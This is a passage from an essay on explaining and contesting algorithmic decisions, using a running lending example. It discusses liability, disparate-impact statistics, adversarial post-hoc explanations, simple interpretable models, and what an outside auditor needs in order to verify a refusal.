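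Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sets a lower standard. Officials usually explain decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, such as "the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him". These explanations leave out nearly everything that happened in the judge's brain, but people can still use them to assess the decision. Zerilli argues that similar explanations are often good enough for neural networks, even if they don't describe the network's calculations. For example, people can predict a chess computer's moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

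Zerilli adds the condition that the explanation must track the system's behaviour. How strict this is depends on which behaviour counts. An explanation that only has to fit most past decisions could still give B's postcode as the cause. If it also has to predict what the model would do with altered files, Zerilli's standard is close to the one Doshi-Velez and colleagues use.

### Liability and statistics

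People can sometimes hold an organization responsible without asking how it reached a decision. Suppose the law made companies strictly liable for injuries their delivery robots cause. A pedestrian knocked down by a robot would have to show that the robot caused the injury, but not why the software failed to stop it. The company would have to pay even if it had been careful. It would also have a reason to find the fault, which it could do more easily than the pedestrian.

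A similar law could require credit bureaus to compensate anyone who is refused a loan because of a false record, whether or not the bureau was careless. This would work well for B if the missed payment was an error, because B would have got the loan without it. But suppose that one bureau wrongly reported A's missed payment and another wrongly reported A's high credit use. Each bureau can truthfully say that the lender would have refused A anyway, so under the but-for test A gets nothing, although both records were false and A should have had the loan. Under the NESS test, both errors are causes. With strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide whether a bureau was at fault, but it still has to decide what caused the refusal.

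Outcome statistics can replace more of the causal inquiry. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a hiring procedure as suspicious if it selects people from a protected group at 80 percent or less of the rate for the most successful group. The original lender approves 16 percent of applicants inside the postcode and 64 percent of those outside, a ratio of 25 percent. That would look suspicious if the rule applied to loans and the postcode stood for a protected group.

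In American discrimination law, a pattern like this can trigger a demand for justification before anyone has found the cause of any individual decision. Vredenburgh thinks this works better than requiring everyone to disclose their motives in advance, because motives are often hidden and a discriminatory decision can look acceptable on its own.

However, the statistics can look fine even when some decisions are discriminatory. If a lender refused 20 reliable applicants because they lived in the postcode and approved 20 unreliable ones from the same place, its approval rate would be unchanged, but the reliable applicants would still have grounds for complaint.

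The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues more generally against the focus on interpretability, in a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. Krishnan first objects that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical method achieves what they describe. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and that they should pursue those aims directly because other methods may achieve them better.

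This is good advice for an auditor who can compare decisions across groups or test a model's accuracy. But it's a stronger objection to looking inside models than to asking for causes. Changing B's religion in the file and rerunning the model can reveal a cause even if nobody can interpret the model.

The same is true of Babic and colleagues' comparison with medicine, in which they point out that doctors trust paracetamol although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Doctors lack an account of the mechanism, but they know that the drug relieves pain, partly from clinical trials, which are interventions. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify the performance of AI systems instead of explaining them after the fact. A bank could use a certificate to decide whether to buy a lending model, but the certificate wouldn't show whether the model had made a mistake about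 B, just as a successful trial doesn't show that a drug helped a particular patient.

### Do we expect more of machines than of people?

In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people who demand transparency from algorithms apply a double standard, since human decision-makers are opaque too. There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and 12 percent the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

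A loan officer who says "I refused B because of the missed payment" could be just as wrong without lying. If the law accepts the officer's explanation, it seems unfair to reject a model because its explanation might not be faithful.

One reply is that giving a reason can change how a person behaves. An officer who has told B that missed payments matter will probably feel some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way. Explanation software puts no such pressure on a lending model. A language model that cites a missed payment in one conversation may not have access to that conversation when it assesses the next applicant.

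Nobody can make the officer forget B's postcode and decide again, but a lender can rerun its model in seconds, so it isn't a double standard to require this test only where it can be run. Vredenburgh argues that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because explaining an algorithm's decisions takes fewer resources.

American courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial tool, to help decide whom to detain before trial. Lazar adds that before such tools existed, no individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes, but now the head of the company that sells COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. A flaw in a widely used model can affect everyone it assesses, not just the customers of one prejudiced loan officer.

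The experiments on self-knowledge are also a reason to trust people less. American discrimination law already uses statistics because employers don't reliably report their motives.

### When the explainer has something to hide

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the lender wants to explain its decisions honestly. But if B is about to sue, the lender has an incentive to give an explanation that B can't use.

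Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider explanations produced after a decision, when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider wants an accurate model and explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the provider can easily get both, because there is no single correct explanation to compare the provider's with. This gives the provider so much freedom that it doesn't need to design its model to fool a particular explanation method. An algorithm also works with a coarse and incomplete picture of the world, which limits what any explanation of it can mention.

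The lender has already had several such opportunities. It could choose how to measure the smallest change to a file, which other applicants to compare B with, or how many overlapping features to list. It could also tell A only about the high credit use. A rule against false explanations wouldn't prevent these choices, because everything the lender said would be true.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organizations making important decisions should use models simple enough to inspect. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that uses only a person's age, sex and number of previous offences. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS.

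Anyone could work out by hand what this model would do with an altered file. The original lending rule has the same advantage. If the lender published "refuse if M or U", A could see that either problem was enough for refusal, and the lender would gain nothing by mentioning only one of them. A published rule is also easier to criticise. People can object to the use of sex as a factor in Rudin's example because they can see it in the rule.

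Babic and colleagues favour simple models for critical decisions where they are available, but doubt that they can replace all complex ones. A simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find and sometimes may not exist, especially for text or images. Developers of the most advanced models are also unlikely to give them up. A court could reasonably ask a lender that uses a large language model whether it tried a simple rule, and how much less accurate that rule would have been.

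A simple model's rule can still be unfair, and a lender can publish a rule without following it. CK's credit bureau gave her information that apparently had little to do with her actual score, and it could have done so even if a three-line rule had produced that score.

### What an outsider would need

To check that the missed payment caused B's refusal, someone outside the lender would need:

- **B's file exactly as the model received it.** This includes anything the lender bought from a credit bureau or worked out for itself.
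- **The whole decision procedure as it stood that day.** A lender may since have retrained its model or moved its cut-off. If the procedure involves chance, the outsider also needs the random settings, or enough reruns to estimate how often the model refuses.
- **Freedom to choose the tests.** If the lender picks the altered files, it can avoid the ones that would embarrass it.
- **A record of what people did with the output.** If a loan officer could overrule the model, rerunning the model tests only part of the decision.
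- **Evidence that the records are genuine.** For example, the lender could deposit a copy of each version of its model with a third party before using it.

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the availability of such evidence "traceability" and treats it as separate from whether anyone can understand the model. If an organization doesn't record the right data while its system is running, nobody can produce an explanation later. An auditor could therefore test a very complicated model if the records were good, but couldn't check even a simple lending rule if the lender had kept poor ones.

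The auditor can use old decisions to test whether the lender has handed over the right model. Suppose the model it supplies would decide a share q of past applications differently from the real one. If the auditor reruns n applications chosen at random and compares the results with the letters that applicants received, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5 percent, 60 applications give a 95 percent chance. This test assumes that the model is deterministic and that nobody overruled it. It also can't distinguish two models that differ only on altered files, so the auditor needs the deposited copy to tell them apart.

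B is unlikely to do any of this alone. Vredenburgh would give people free experts and advocates, like the caseworkers who used to help people claim welfare in Indiana. When the state tried automating its system, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that one person couldn't see from a single letter.

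### What each task requires

Most applicants don't need all of this evidence, and some people who hold lenders to account need different evidence. The table uses the lending example, where the lender's system includes its cut-offs and procedures.

| Task | Causes inside the system | Causes in the world | Justification | Outcome statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a refusal | Usually needed, to know which entry or rule to dispute | Sometimes, for example if the lender's own charges led to the missed payment | Needed if B objects to the rule and not just to the entry | Can give grounds for suspicion |
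| Correcting a mistake | Needed, to see whether the mistake changed the decision | Not needed, though B must show what really happened | Not needed unless the rule itself is the mistake | Can show that similar mistakes are common |
| Compensating someone | Needed to link a false record to the refusal, even under strict liability | Needed, to show what the refusal cost them | Needed only if liability depends on whether the lender acted reasonably | Can help to estimate the loss |
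| Auditing a lender | Needed to find out which facts the system uses | Needed only to explain why groups differ | Needed once the audit finds a troubling gap | Needed to find gaps between groups |
| Setting policy | Rarely needed for single decisions | Needed, to predict what a new rule would do | Needed, to defend the rule in public | Needed, to see how large the problem is |
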